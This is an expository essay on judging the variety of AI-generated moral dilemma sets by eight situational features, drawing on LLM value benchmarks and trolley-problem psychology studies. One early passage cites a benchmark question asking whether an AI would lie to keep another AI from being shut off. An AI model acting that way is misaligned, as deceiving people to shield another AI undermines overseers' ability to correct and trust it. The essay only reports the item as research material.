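# Morally relevant features as measures of diversity in AI-generated moral dilemmas

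## What a dilemma set measures and why its variety matters

In a moral dilemma, someone has to choose between two actions and has a good moral reason for each. Psychologists have used written dilemmas for decades to study how people judge right and wrong. More recently, researchers have given them to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out which values a model's answers favor when it cannot serve all of them. The answer to a single dilemma could depend on some detail of the story, so researchers use a dilemma set, a collection of written scenarios that each require a choice between options serving different values.

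Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, found 45 datasets for testing the moral judgment of language models. The vast majority trace back to three earlier ones (ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101), which rely mainly on Reddit and crowdworkers, and Clausen and colleagues think this has kept the material narrow. Having a language model write the dilemmas is one way to broaden it, because a model can produce thousands cheaply. But these can still be the same dilemma with the names changed, so anyone who builds such a set has to show that it is varied.

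### How researchers make and use a set

Researchers usually pick seeds (values, topics or both), prompt a model to write dilemmas based on them, and filter the output.

For *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) used three values as seeds (honesty, justice and respect for autonomy), along with 20 handwritten settings in areas like family, healthcare and the workplace. They asked GPT-4o for 200 dilemmas for each setting and each of the three pairs of values, or 12,000 in total. In one, a teenager learns that a younger sibling has been lying about finishing homework and has to decide whether to tell their parents. A second model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, then checked whether each option served its intended value, and proposed edits to 4,055 of the dilemmas, about a third. Some of those edits only fixed formatting, but a share this large still suggests that asking for a particular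 value conflict does not reliably produce one.

Agarwal and Choudhury gave the dilemmas to GPT-5-mini and had it answer "A" or "B". In English, it chose honesty over justice 56.8% of the time, justice over autonomy 69.5% of the time, and autonomy over honesty only 30.0% of the time. These choices rank honesty first, justice second, and autonomy third.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,040 short questions about how an AI would behave, such as whether it would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten full dilemmas, and the researchers drew 3,000 at random. The same model listed the values behind each option and sorted them into 16 classes. Each choice counts as a win for some values over others. If a model discloses that data was faked even though this will hurt sick children, truthfulness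 wins over protection. To rank this many values, the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and give more points for beating a highly rated opponent than a weak one. Privacy ranked first or second for every flagship model tested. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but only 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

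Any such ranking is an average over the situations in the set. A model might pick the honest option in 80% of low-stakes dilemmas and 40% of high-stakes ones. If nine tenths of the set is low-stakes, the model picks honesty 76% of the time (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40), and honesty looks like a top priority. If nine tenths is high-stakes, the same model picks honesty 44% of the time, less often than it picks the alternative.

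Some evidence suggests that real rankings move like this. Chiu and colleagues recalculated their rankings separately for values that concerned humans and values that concerned other AI systems. Averaged over ten models, Justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans, while Truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. Those are large shifts in a list of 16. But the researchers sorted existing dilemmas instead of editing them, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the shifts.

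### How researchers currently show that a set is varied

The largest set of this kind comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They were looking for contradictions in model specs, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. From a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, they drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a user question that forced a trade-off between the two values, then rewrote it twice, once to lean heavily toward each value. Three models shared the writing. After the researchers removed refusals and unfinished attempts, over 410,000 scenarios remained. Twelve models answered them. Claude 4 Opus then named the values that stood out in each model's answers, and the researchers counted these under 26 categories,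 using the scenarios on which the models disagreed most.

The two arguments for variety are the random pairs of values and a check with text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, calculated so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Zhang and colleagues picked a scenario at random, then kept adding whichever scenario was farthest from those already picked, and stopped once the next one would be too close to its neighbors. By this method they count about 300,000 scenarios different enough for models to answer them differently. At least 150,000 of those differ in topic or in the opinion the user expresses.

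Two scenarios can count as "different enough" and still be close to the same moral dilemma. The example given for a distance of 0.4, the threshold for selecting scenarios, is a pair of questions from two parents. One has an offer to run a renewable energy startup, and the other could co-found a startup with a former colleague. Both would work 70 to 80 hours a week, and both have two young children who want more of their time, a spouse who is struggling, and a father who was always working. The jobs and the children's ages differ, but in both cases the same people stand to lose the same thing, and they could not get it back.

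Zhang and colleagues note that real biological and chemical risks are underrepresented in their set because safety measures blocked many of the requests to write about them. The stakes of these risks are among the highest, but measuring the distance between the surviving texts would not reveal the gap.

*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese, built from a list of 158 value concepts such as environmental safety. Models proposed scenarios and characters for each concept, then wrote a dilemma from each character's point of view. An embedding model helped remove near-duplicates, and human annotators checked the results and added complications. The benchmark scores how many relevant considerations a model's answer covers, so it does not rank values. As evidence of variety, the paper cites the 158 concepts and a plot of 2,500 dilemmas, in which texts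 with similar meanings sit near each other and the points spread widely. It describes the plot as an intuitive view, not a strict analysis. It also reports the share of dilemmas in each category of value, such as 12.35% for human rights and 1.88% for health.

Smaller sets are described the same way. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) describes 36 scenarios across 12 pairs of values and 3 domains, and *GYROval* (2026) arranges its items in 224 combinations of theme, modality and facet. These counts are useful because a set that never mentions health reveals little about medical choices. But a set could cover every value and topic on its list and still consist almost entirely of mild, fixable harms to one person.

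### Feature, topic, wording and value

Here, a feature is a property of the situation in a dilemma, such as how many people are harmed. It is separate from the topic (what the story is about), the wording, and the values in conflict. Two invented dilemmas show the difference.

In the bank dilemma, a clerk checking a stranger's loan application notices a debt he left out. If she reports it, he will lose a deposit worth three months' pay, which he could save up again. If she keeps quiet, nobody will find out. In the beekeeper dilemma, a park ranger finds that a beekeeper he has never met has put hives in a nature reserve, where they are crowding out wild bees. If the ranger removes the hives, the beekeeper will lose honey worth three months' income, which next year's harvest could make up. If he leaves them, the wild bees will keep declining.

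The two stories differ in topic, wording and the values at stake, since the clerk weighs honesty against compassion and the ranger weighs nature against someone's livelihood. But enforcing the rule causes harm with the same features in both. One stranger would certainly suffer a moderate loss that he can recover from, and the person choosing would cause it directly, as a side effect of doing a job.

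Now suppose the ranger finds hives belonging to forty beekeepers, each of whom would lose three months' income. A few words have changed and the topic and values are the same, but the number of people affected has gone from one to forty. Many readers would want the ranger to think harder before acting.

An embedding check could easily get these cases backwards, counting the bank and beekeeper dilemmas as variety and deleting one of the two beekeeper dilemmas as a duplicate. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on financial text and found that they generally struggled to capture numerical details, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. People tend to reverse a written decision by changing a word or two, so the two versions share most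 of their vocabulary (an average overlap of about 0.715, where 1 means identical). When they restate a decision faithfully, they replace nearly every word, and the overlap drops to about 0.062. Embeddings can detect such reversals to some extent, but how well they do so depends heavily on the model and the task. In a balanced test, their scores ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing.

Researchers who want to study a feature already make edits like the one to the beekeeper dilemma. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes replacing an anonymous stranger with a family member while keeping the physical consequences the same. Features can also change by accident. In one D2VBench dilemma, about a pesticide dealer whose products pollute a river, the annotators' revision raised the stakes by adding poisoned villagers and the threat of bankruptcy, while the topic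 and value label stayed the same.

Wording also matters. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) varied wording and features separately in three scenarios, crossing five paraphrases with five steps of escalation, such as a chemical spill that threatens more and more harm. Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. A good set therefore needs varied wording too, so that one odd phrasing does not decide the result.

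### The eight features

The proposal examined here is to judge the variety of a dilemma set by the features that change people's moral judgments. Psychologists have tested several of them directly: Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, for example, found that judgments on 46 dilemmas responded to all four of the factors they controlled, including intention. The eight features are:

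- Stakes: how serious the harm is for each person it reaches.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the harm or make up for it.
- Number affected: how many people the harm reaches.
- Uncertainty: how likely the harm is, as far as the person choosing can tell.
- Relationship to the victim: whether the victim is a stranger, a friend or a relative of the person choosing.
- Role obligations: what the person choosing owes others because of a position, such as nurse or parent.
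- Personal agency: whether the person choosing does the harm directly, brings it about indirectly or lets it happen.
- Intention: whether the harm is a means to the goal or a side effect.

No published scheme appears to cover all eight. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) comes close, with a benchmark that crosses six moral conflicts, five relationships, five domains and five complications to give 750 combinations, with one dilemma for each. But each dilemma has only one complication, and an irreversible choice and an uncertain outcome are both complications, so the plan never combines them. The benchmark then keeps only the 196 dilemmas on which three judge models disagreed enough, and this filter does nothing to preserve the original even spread. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates over 84,000 samples while controlling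 personal force (whether the harm is direct), intention, the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, and relationships. It does not list reversibility or uncertainty among its variables.

### Levels, cells and distributions

A level is one setting of a feature. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), for instance, uses four levels of severity (minor, moderate, major and critical) and four levels of closeness (stranger, acquaintance, friend and family). A cell is a combination of one level from each of several features, such as a critical wrong by a friend. Those two features make 16 cells.

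The table below describes an invented set of 100 dilemmas with two features at two levels each.

| | One person affected | Many people affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible harm | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Irreversible harm | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The marginal distribution of a feature is how often each of its levels occurs, shown in the totals. Here both features split 50 to 50. The joint distribution is how often each combination of levels occurs, shown in the four inner cells. It is very uneven, with 90 of the 100 dilemmas in two cells. If a model acts more cautiously when harm is irreversible, the set gives little basis for deciding whether permanence or numbers made the difference. A set with 25 dilemmas in every cell would avoid this problem but have the same totals, so a diversity score that uses only the totals would be the same for both sets.

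Features tend to occur together in dilemmas that people post online. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) labeled 135 dilemmas from Reddit, and an early version of its scheme rated reversibility and several other properties. The paper dropped those ratings, largely because they mostly rose and fell with severity. Someone generating new dilemmas can ask for the missing combinations, such as a serious loss that the victim can fully recover from. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight features with two levels each make 256 combinations, and with three levels each they make 6,561, so a set of 12,000 dilemmas would average fewer than two per combination.

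## How the size, permanence and likelihood of harm change moral judgments

Features can be combined in so many ways that someone designing a dilemma set has to choose which ones to vary. One good reason to vary a feature is evidence that people judge differently when it changes. This evidence is uneven for the four features that describe the harm itself. Experiments show clear effects of numbers and probabilities. Severity matters a lot in some stories and hardly at all in others, and there is very little evidence about reversibility.

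### Stakes

In most dilemmas, the action causes one harm and prevents another, so raising the stakes can mean making either harm worse, or both. For example, a nurse could more easily justify breaking a rule to help a patient if the patient were sicker, but less easily if doing so put someone else in greater danger.

The simplest experiments describe a harm without a benefit to weigh against it. In *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, Rottman and Young (2019) showed 177 American adults short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked them to rate each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 100 (extremely wrong). Every act had a milder and a worse version, such as throwing a small or a large rock at a farm animal. For harmful acts, people rated the worse version about 14 points higher, a little under half the usual spread in the ratings (d = 0.44). In a second study, 81 people saw both versions,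 and the gap was 12 points.

The gap was much smaller, 4 points and then 3, for acts that people condemn as impure, such as eating a small or a large amount of flesh from a dead person, so how much severity matters depends on the kind of wrong. The 14-point gap also reflects more than stakes as defined here, because some pairs changed how often the act happened (starving a goat once or frequently) or how many victims it had (punching one person or 20).

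The effect of harm on moral judgments is more complicated when the harmful act also brings a benefit. *Your Money or Your Life* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2013) used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and someone can save them by sacrificing one. Each of 546 volunteers read one version, set in a mine. In some versions, a visitor called Peter could pull a lever to send the trolley onto a side track, where it would hit one miner. In others, he could push a large miner off a bridge into its path. The severity of the harm also varied, and in the mildest version the trolley threatened only rucksacks containing phones and laptops. The table shows the percentage of people who said Peter's action was not morally wrong.

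| Harm to the one and to the five | Pulling the lever | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 85% | 18% |
| Loss of legs | 86% | 23% |
| Broken legs | 89% | 28% |
| Severe bruising | 83% | 14% |
| Crushed belongings | 92% | 70% |

People gave almost the same answers whether the harm was death or bruising. This does not show that they ignore severity, because the harm to the one miner and the harm to the other five shrank together. The choice was always between harm to one person and the same harm to five, so people who weighed the harm against the benefit could give the same answer every time. The only large change came when Peter pushed a rucksack instead of a person.

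A second study by Gold and colleagues had the same limitation. In its dilemma, a faulty camera in a sauna was about to broadcast five naked strangers on the internet, and Peter could expose one other person instead. In one version, the people exposed would suffer extreme emotional distress, and in another, religious extremists would kill them. Approval did not differ significantly between these two versions, whether Peter pressed a switch (50% for distress, 64% for death) or pushed someone in front of the camera (22% and 20%).

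The severity of harm clearly matters when it differs between the two sides. Gold and colleagues describe an experiment by John Mikhail in which no participant thought it permissible to throw a switch that would save five million dollars' worth of railway equipment but kill a man. Stakes also depend on what a loss means to the person who suffers it. In *It's personal*, Millar, Starmans and colleagues (2016) asked people about destroying one object to save five others. People found this less acceptable when it required destroying the object directly and the objects were personally important.

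Much of the standard material in this field keeps the stakes at life and death. In *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) reviewed tests of moral decision-making with life-and-death content and found 20 studies that had developed or checked one. They left out lower-stakes tests, partly because professional guidelines often settle what to do in those cases. They judged only two tests sound, and considered both too narrow to serve as a gold standard. The Defining Issues Test measures which considerations matter most to people in a few dilemmas, and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures how far people agree that harm is permissible if it does more good overall and that everyone's interests count equally. Psychologists also built these tests to compare people with one another, so even a sound one reveals little about how judgments change when a situation becomes more serious.

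There is good evidence that people judge a worse harm more harshly when nothing offsets it, but much less evidence about how they weigh a moderate harm against a serious one, which is the choice many everyday dilemmas present.

### Number affected

The other side of the choice matters for numbers too. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, compared two ways in which people might weigh the numbers:

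- Difference = lives saved − lives ended
- Ratio = lives saved ÷ lives ended

Killing 99 people to save 100 and killing one to save two both save one more person than they kill, but the ratios of people saved to people killed are 1.01 and 2. In the first study, 110 people each read one scenario about a man who could save a group from a terrorist attack by killing one or more bystanders, and rated whether he should do it from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). The average rating was −2.23 for killing 99 to save 100, 0.11 for killing one to save two, and 2.20 for killing one to save 100. The scenario accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings, a large effect for this kind of research.

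Two follow-up studies kept the ratio at 2 and changed the totals, so that people read about killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20, or 100 to save 200. With a bare description like the one in the first study, 49%, 48% and 59% of people were in favor. With a detailed story about shooting down a missile, the figures were 80%, 80% and 77%. Neither set of differences was statistically significant. With about 130 people each, these studies could have missed a small effect of the totals, but not one as large as the effect of the ratio.

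Other researchers have found the same pattern with different materials. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes 21 scenarios in which people decided how many soldiers to save by sacrificing other people. They saved a larger share when each sacrifice saved more soldiers, and about the same share whenever the ratio of lives saved to lives lost was the same. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, the number of lives saved increased across four levels, and the probability of a utilitarian judgment (one that favors saving the larger number) rose from 38% to 50%. The probability that people said they would make the utilitarian choice themselves rose from 30% to 58%. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* reports that people were more willing to sacrifice one life for 15 than for five, both in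 a standard trolley problem and when the sacrifice meant pushing someone off a footbridge. Of the four features, this one has the most consistent support.

Support rises far less than proportionally with the number of people saved, however. In the first study by Ryazanov and colleagues, saving 100 people instead of two, 50 times as many, raised support only from 48% to 80%. Part of the reason is that support cannot go above 100%. Ryazanov and colleagues also argue that people follow something like threshold deontology, the view that killing is wrong unless it does enough good to override the rule. Someone who requires at least five lives saved for each life lost will refuse to kill one person to save two but agree to kill one to save ten, and saving even more makes no difference to their decision. In a group of people with different thresholds, support grows only as the ratio passes more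 of them. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* fits this account. People did not find it acceptable to sacrifice one life for one other, and where they accepted sacrificing one to save more, they considered it allowed but not required.

*Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021) summarizes research on "psychic numbing", which suggests that people respond more to one person's suffering than to the suffering of many, and care less about each additional victim. According to *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, people even saw a harm as less serious and less immoral when it affected several people instead of one.

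A number is easier to judge when there is another to compare it with. *Moral preference reversals*, a series of six studies with 719 people, compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one indirectly to save a few. People who rated each action separately thought the direct killing was worse. When people saw the two together, the order reversed, presumably because the difference in lives saved was now obvious. Dilemma sets normally present one scenario at a time, so a number may have less influence there than in a side-by-side comparison.

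These results favor dilemma sets in which the number of people affected grows by multiples, such as one, ten and a hundred. Christensen and colleagues similarly sorted their dilemmas by whether the action would save 5–10 people, 11–50, 100–150 or thousands. The results also suggest recording the numbers on both sides of each dilemma. Going from one beekeeper to forty makes the ranger's choice harder because the benefit to the wild bees stays the same. If the benefit also grew fortyfold, people might judge the two versions alike.

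### Reversibility

Direct experiments on reversibility appear to be rare, and the closest evidence comes from the two studies by Gold and colleagues. Losing both legs is permanent, while broken legs usually heal, but 23% of people accepted pushing the miner when he would lose his legs and 28% when he would break them, which was not a significant difference. In one version of the sauna story, the people exposed would lose their jobs and never find new ones, and in another, each would lose a contract worth £10,000. The permanent loss did not seem worse to people, as 43% accepted pushing someone in front of the camera when he would lose his job and 33% when he would lose the contract, and this difference was not significant either.

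These comparisons are weak tests. The five people faced the same permanent or temporary harm as the one, so any effect of permanence could have canceled out. The versions also differed in more than permanence, since losing a leg is worse than breaking one even while both are painful. The reversibility ratings of Reddit dilemmas had the same problem. A better experiment would use two harms that people rate as equally serious, only one of them reversible, and put the reversible one on just one side of the choice.

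For now, the case for including reversibility rests more on ethical argument than on measured effects. The argument is that people make mistakes, and a reversible choice leaves time to correct them. Suppose the ranger is not sure the hives are causing the harm to the wild bees. If he moves the hives and turns out to be wrong, he can bring them back, which he couldn't do if he had destroyed them. He therefore has a reason to prefer moving them even if he thinks they are probably the cause.

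Permanence partly overlaps with severity and uncertainty. Arguably, a permanent loss is a bigger loss, and keeping options open is valuable only to someone who might be wrong. A separate label for permanence is still useful because two dilemmas can match in severity and uncertainty while only one gives the character a chance to change course. It is worth finding out whether that difference changes the answer.

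### Uncertainty

Traditional dilemmas remove uncertainty by stating exactly what will happen. Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Moral Hindsight*, put it back. They wrote six dilemmas about matters such as vaccination, dam building and genetically modified corn, in which an action could prevent a serious problem but might have harmful side effects. Each of 671 people judged one dilemma in one of three conditions:

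- In foresight, nobody yet knew whether the side effects would happen.
- In bad hindsight, the action had gone ahead and the side effects had happened.
- In good hindsight, the action had gone ahead and the side effects had not happened.

In the foresight group, 31% of people judged the action impermissible, compared with 43% in the bad hindsight group and 19% in the good hindsight group. The difference between the two hindsight groups is medium-sized (Cohen's h, a measure for comparing percentages, is 0.53).

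Fleischhut and colleagues also asked how likely the side effects had been. They told the hindsight groups to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but their estimates still depended on it. The average estimate was 46% among people who did not know the outcome, 61% among those told that the side effects had occurred and 29% among those told that they had not. This suggests that knowing the outcome changed how risky the action seemed, and that the perceived risk changed the moral judgment. But people might also have adjusted their estimates to fit judgments they had already made, or assumed that the experts in the stories should have seen the harm coming.

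The effect appeared only among the 274 people who said their main reason was a trade-off between costs and benefits. The other 397 also changed their probability estimates, but their moral judgments did not change accordingly. The dilemma about state credit for a failing company did not fit the pattern either. Byrne and Timmons (2018), in *Moral hindsight for good actions and the effects of imagined alternatives*, found a further limit when they asked whether someone should have run into traffic to save a friend. A good outcome made people more likely to say yes, but a bad outcome did not make them less likely to.

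Researchers can use hindsight to study uncertainty, but a dilemma set can't use it as a level because the character in a dilemma has not acted yet. Stated probabilities suit a set better. In two of their 2023 studies, Ryazanov and colleagues used the missile story, in which a man called Bob can set off an explosion to destroy a missile, but the explosion may kill other people. The number of people at risk rose as the probability fell, which kept the expected number of deaths the same. For example, a 1% chance of killing 400 people and a certainty of killing four both give four expected deaths. In one study (616 participants), the deaths caused by the explosion were uncertain. In the other (603 participants), the benefit of acting was uncertain, because the missile might not hit anyone if Bob did nothing. The table shows how confident participants were that Bob should act, on a scale from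 −5 to 5.

| Probability | Harm uncertain, benefit certain | Harm certain, benefit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.18 | −0.41 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 2.09 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.62 |

When the harm was uncertain, its probability made no significant difference, and people seemed to multiply it by the number of possible victims. When the benefit was uncertain, support fell sharply, even though the expected number of lives saved had not changed. People would kill to prevent deaths that were otherwise certain but were reluctant to kill for a small chance of preventing many. A label that records only "uncertain outcome" would therefore combine uncertain harms with uncertain benefits, which people treat very differently.

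The 2021 experiments complicate the result for harm because ratings also depended on the starting risk. Ryazanov and colleagues told people that a plan would save two lives but raise the risk of death for four bystanders by 25 percentage points. Each version added one expected death (0.25 × 4). The average rating was 1.55 when the risk rose from 0% to 25%, and it fell steadily to −0.55 when the risk rose from 75% to 100%. A similar change in the risk to the people being saved made no significant difference.

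Both sets of results make sense if people looked mainly at the final risk. A group of four facing a 25% risk can expect one death, while a group of four facing a 100% risk will lose everyone. A follow-up with 329 people supports this explanation: the final risk had a strong effect, and the size of the increase had no significant effect. But the starting risk also seems to matter somewhat. In another study, people opposed raising the risk from 0% to 95% (−1.85) and slightly favored raising it from 95% to 100% (0.75). A dilemma about a victim who is already in danger may therefore differ from one about a victim who was safe, even if the action adds the same risk.

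Many generated dilemmas will express likelihood only through a word such as "might". *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which people favored the utilitarian option less when the text said that outcomes "might" happen than when it said they "will". It suggests that when outcomes are uncertain, people may discount the benefits, rely more on rules, or worry more about losses. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right because "might" applied to both the harm and the benefit.

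An uncertain outcome is different from missing information. "The dam may make the drinking water worse, and nobody knows how likely that is" describes uncertainty. A dilemma that never mentions the water leaves readers to imagine the consequences, and they may imagine different ones. Fleischhut and colleagues addressed this by asking people in a pilot study whether they needed more information to make a judgment. The researchers then either added the information or wrote that it was not available.

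*Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues) found across seven studies with 968 people that readers' intuitions about what an action would do can override the outcome the text explicitly states. In the bank dilemma, for instance, the text says that nobody will find out if the clerk keeps quiet, but a reader who has worked in a bank may not believe it.

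### How the four features combine

A small chance of a large, irreversible harm combines all four features. In the missile study, Ryazanov and colleagues found no sign that the potential for disaster made people reject such a gamble more often than a smaller, certain harm. When saving five lives carried a 1% chance of killing 400 people, 78% of participants said Bob should act, compared with 64% when it meant certainly killing four. If anything, people were more comfortable with the gamble, although probability had no significant effect in the study as a whole. Numbness to large numbers might have contributed, since 400 deaths may not feel a hundred times as bad as four.

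This result does not show how people judge catastrophes, because a pandemic or a war can kill far more than 400 people. Every harm in the missile study was a death, so the study also did not test two of the four features, severity and permanence. A version comparing a 1% chance of breaking 400 people's legs with the certainty of breaking four people's legs would change both together. To separate them, researchers would also need a harm that is serious but fully reversible and one that is minor but permanent, such as a small scar.

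## How relationships, roles, agency and intention change moral judgments

Stakes, numbers, permanence and likelihood describe the harm itself. But people can judge the same harm very differently depending on who causes it, who suffers it and how it happens.

In the best-known example, the trolley problem, people are much more willing to divert the trolley onto a side track (the switch case) than to push a large man off a bridge into its path (the footbridge case), even though each choice kills one person and saves five.

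*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. In the loop case, someone diverts the trolley onto a side track, as in the switch case, but it stops before reaching the five only because it hits a worker on that track.

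The loop case helps separate two differences between the switch and push cases. Pushing the man takes physical force, and his death is the means of saving the five. In the switch case, nobody uses force on anyone, and the worker's death is a side effect. The loop case keeps the switch but makes the death a means, and support falls by 9 percentage points. It falls by another 21 points when someone has to push. This separates the two effects only roughly, since many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop case is intended or merely foreseen.

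The three cases ranked in the same order in all 42 countries, but the level of support varied. The participants were volunteers, and about a third were young, college-educated men. Gold and colleagues found far less support for pushing in their mine story (18%), so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

### Four factors in 46 dilemmas

Christensen and colleagues tested a wider range of stories by revising dilemmas that psychologists had already used in many experiments. One problem with the older material was that it confounded two properties. In an earlier version of the set, every dilemma that involved harming someone directly also used the harm as a means, while only half of the indirect ones did. If people disliked the direct dilemmas more, either property could have been the reason.

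The revised set has 23 stories, each in a direct and an indirect version. In all of them, the character can kill someone to save a larger number of people. Christensen and colleagues classified the dilemmas by four factors:

- Personal force: whether the character carries out the harm or only starts a process that causes it.
- Benefit recipient: whether the character is among the people saved.
- Evitability: whether the victim would otherwise live or would die anyway.
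- Intention: whether the victim's death is a means of saving the others or a side effect.

The researchers also removed details that could change the answers for other reasons. In one dilemma, the character can save a city by pushing a plant foreman into an overheating part of a nuclear reactor. They cut a suggestion that the plant had ignored safety rules, which could make the foreman seem partly to blame. They also cut the assurance in two other dilemmas that nobody would ever find out, and dropped dilemmas about lesser wrongs such as lying, which might seem trivial next to killing. Because people lean toward doing nothing when they read "kill" and toward acting when they read "save", every dilemma now uses both words in its second paragraph and neither in the final question. The direct and indirect versions are also about the same length, averaging 130 and 135 words in English.

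Forty-three Spanish-speaking students then read the dilemmas and rated whether they would do what the story proposed, from 1 (no) to 7 (yes). The table shows the average ratings.

| Factor | More acceptable | Less acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Personal force | Starting a process that kills: 4.72 | Killing directly: 4.07 |
| Evitability | Victim would die anyway: 4.63 | Victim would otherwise live: 4.15 |
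| Intention | Death is a side effect: 4.55 | Death is a means: 4.24 |
| Benefit recipient | Character is also saved: 4.51 | Only others are saved: 4.28 |

All four differences were statistically significant, although the one for benefit recipient only just was. Five of the six possible pairs of factors also interacted, which means that the effect of one factor depended on the other:

- Students were less willing to use a death as a means when they had to kill directly (3.81, compared with 4.33 for a side effect). When they killed indirectly, the difference was too small to be significant (4.66 and 4.77).
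- The same was true when the victim would otherwise live (3.89 and 4.41) but not when the victim would die anyway (4.58 and 4.69).
- When only others benefited, students strongly preferred side effects to means (4.68 and 3.87). When the character would also be saved, they slightly preferred means (4.60 and 4.42), but the evidence for this reversal is weak.
- Being among those saved made students more willing to kill indirectly (4.94, compared with 4.49 when only others were saved), but made no difference to killing directly (4.08 and 4.06).
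- Knowing that the victim would die anyway raised the ratings more for indirect killing (by 0.60) than for direct killing (by 0.36).

If the researchers had used only victims who were going to die anyway, they might have concluded that intention hardly matters. This is a good reason to include many combinations of features in a dilemma set, even when studying mainly one feature.

Christensen and colleagues relied on existing stories, so their study has more dilemmas for some combinations of features than for others. Only seven of the 46 dilemmas, for example, combine direct killing with a side effect. No story appears in every combination, so some of the apparent effects could come from differences between the stories in each group.

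Two of the four factors, evitability and benefit recipient, are also missing from the list of eight features. A set of dilemmas could be balanced on all eight and still contain only victims who would otherwise be safe. This gap matters because evitability had one of the two largest effects in the study.

### Personal agency

Harming someone "directly" can mean several things. Christensen and colleagues describe a definition by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues, in which harm is direct only if the force that hits the victim comes from the character's own muscles. Christensen and colleagues focus instead on whether the character carries out the harm or sets it in motion, whatever the tool. Shooting someone at close range is therefore indirect by Greene's definition, because the gun supplies the force, but arguably direct by Christensen's.

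The strongest evidence concerns physical force. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Each person judged a trolley dilemma and a dilemma with the same structure about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea, rating the action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). The table shows how much lower the average rating was when the action required physical force, in the part of the study that tested this.

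| Cluster | Trolley | Speedboat |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Western | 0.59 | 0.51 |

These effects were small to medium but appeared in every cluster and in both stories. Bago and colleagues excluded 81% of participants from this analysis, most often for already knowing dilemmas of this kind. The effect of force remained when they included everyone.

Few everyday dilemmas involve physical force, however. A manager who fires someone face to face is more directly involved than one who has another department send a letter, but neither uses force. Researchers would need to test whether the trolley results apply to this kind of directness.

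Moral judgments also depend on whether someone acts or fails to act. In three experiments reported in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) found that people judged a harmful act, such as lying, to be worse than an equivalent omission, such as intentionally withholding the truth.

Standard dilemmas make this preference hard to detect. In the trolley cases and in all 46 of Christensen and colleagues' dilemmas, the character either acts and kills someone or does nothing. Someone who objects to killing will refuse to act, but so will someone who would rather not get involved. The bank dilemma has the opposite structure, because the clerk must act to be honest and can hide the debt by doing nothing. A reader who always prefers inaction would look principled in the trolley cases but dishonest in the bank dilemma. A set of dilemmas needs both structures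 to distinguish respect for rules from a preference for inaction.

Evitability, or whether the harm could be avoided, can also affect how we see the character's contribution to it. In one of Christensen and colleagues' dilemmas, a helicopter is too heavy to stay in the air, and the character can save the others on board by throwing out a patient. If nobody does, everyone will die, including the patient. In one of the studies by Ryazanov and colleagues, people were more willing to add to the risk of bystanders who were already likely to die.

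This may be partly because the victim has little or nothing left to lose. Evitability therefore overlaps with stakes, as could easily happen in ordinary dilemmas. If another agency were going to destroy the beekeeper's hives next week, he would lose much less by their removal today than a reader of the story might think.

### Intention

A simple way to tell a means from a side effect is to imagine that the victim escapes. In the switch case, if the worker on the side track jumps clear, the five still survive, so the worker's death would be a side effect. If the man on the footbridge jumps clear, the trolley kills the five, so hitting him is the means of saving them.

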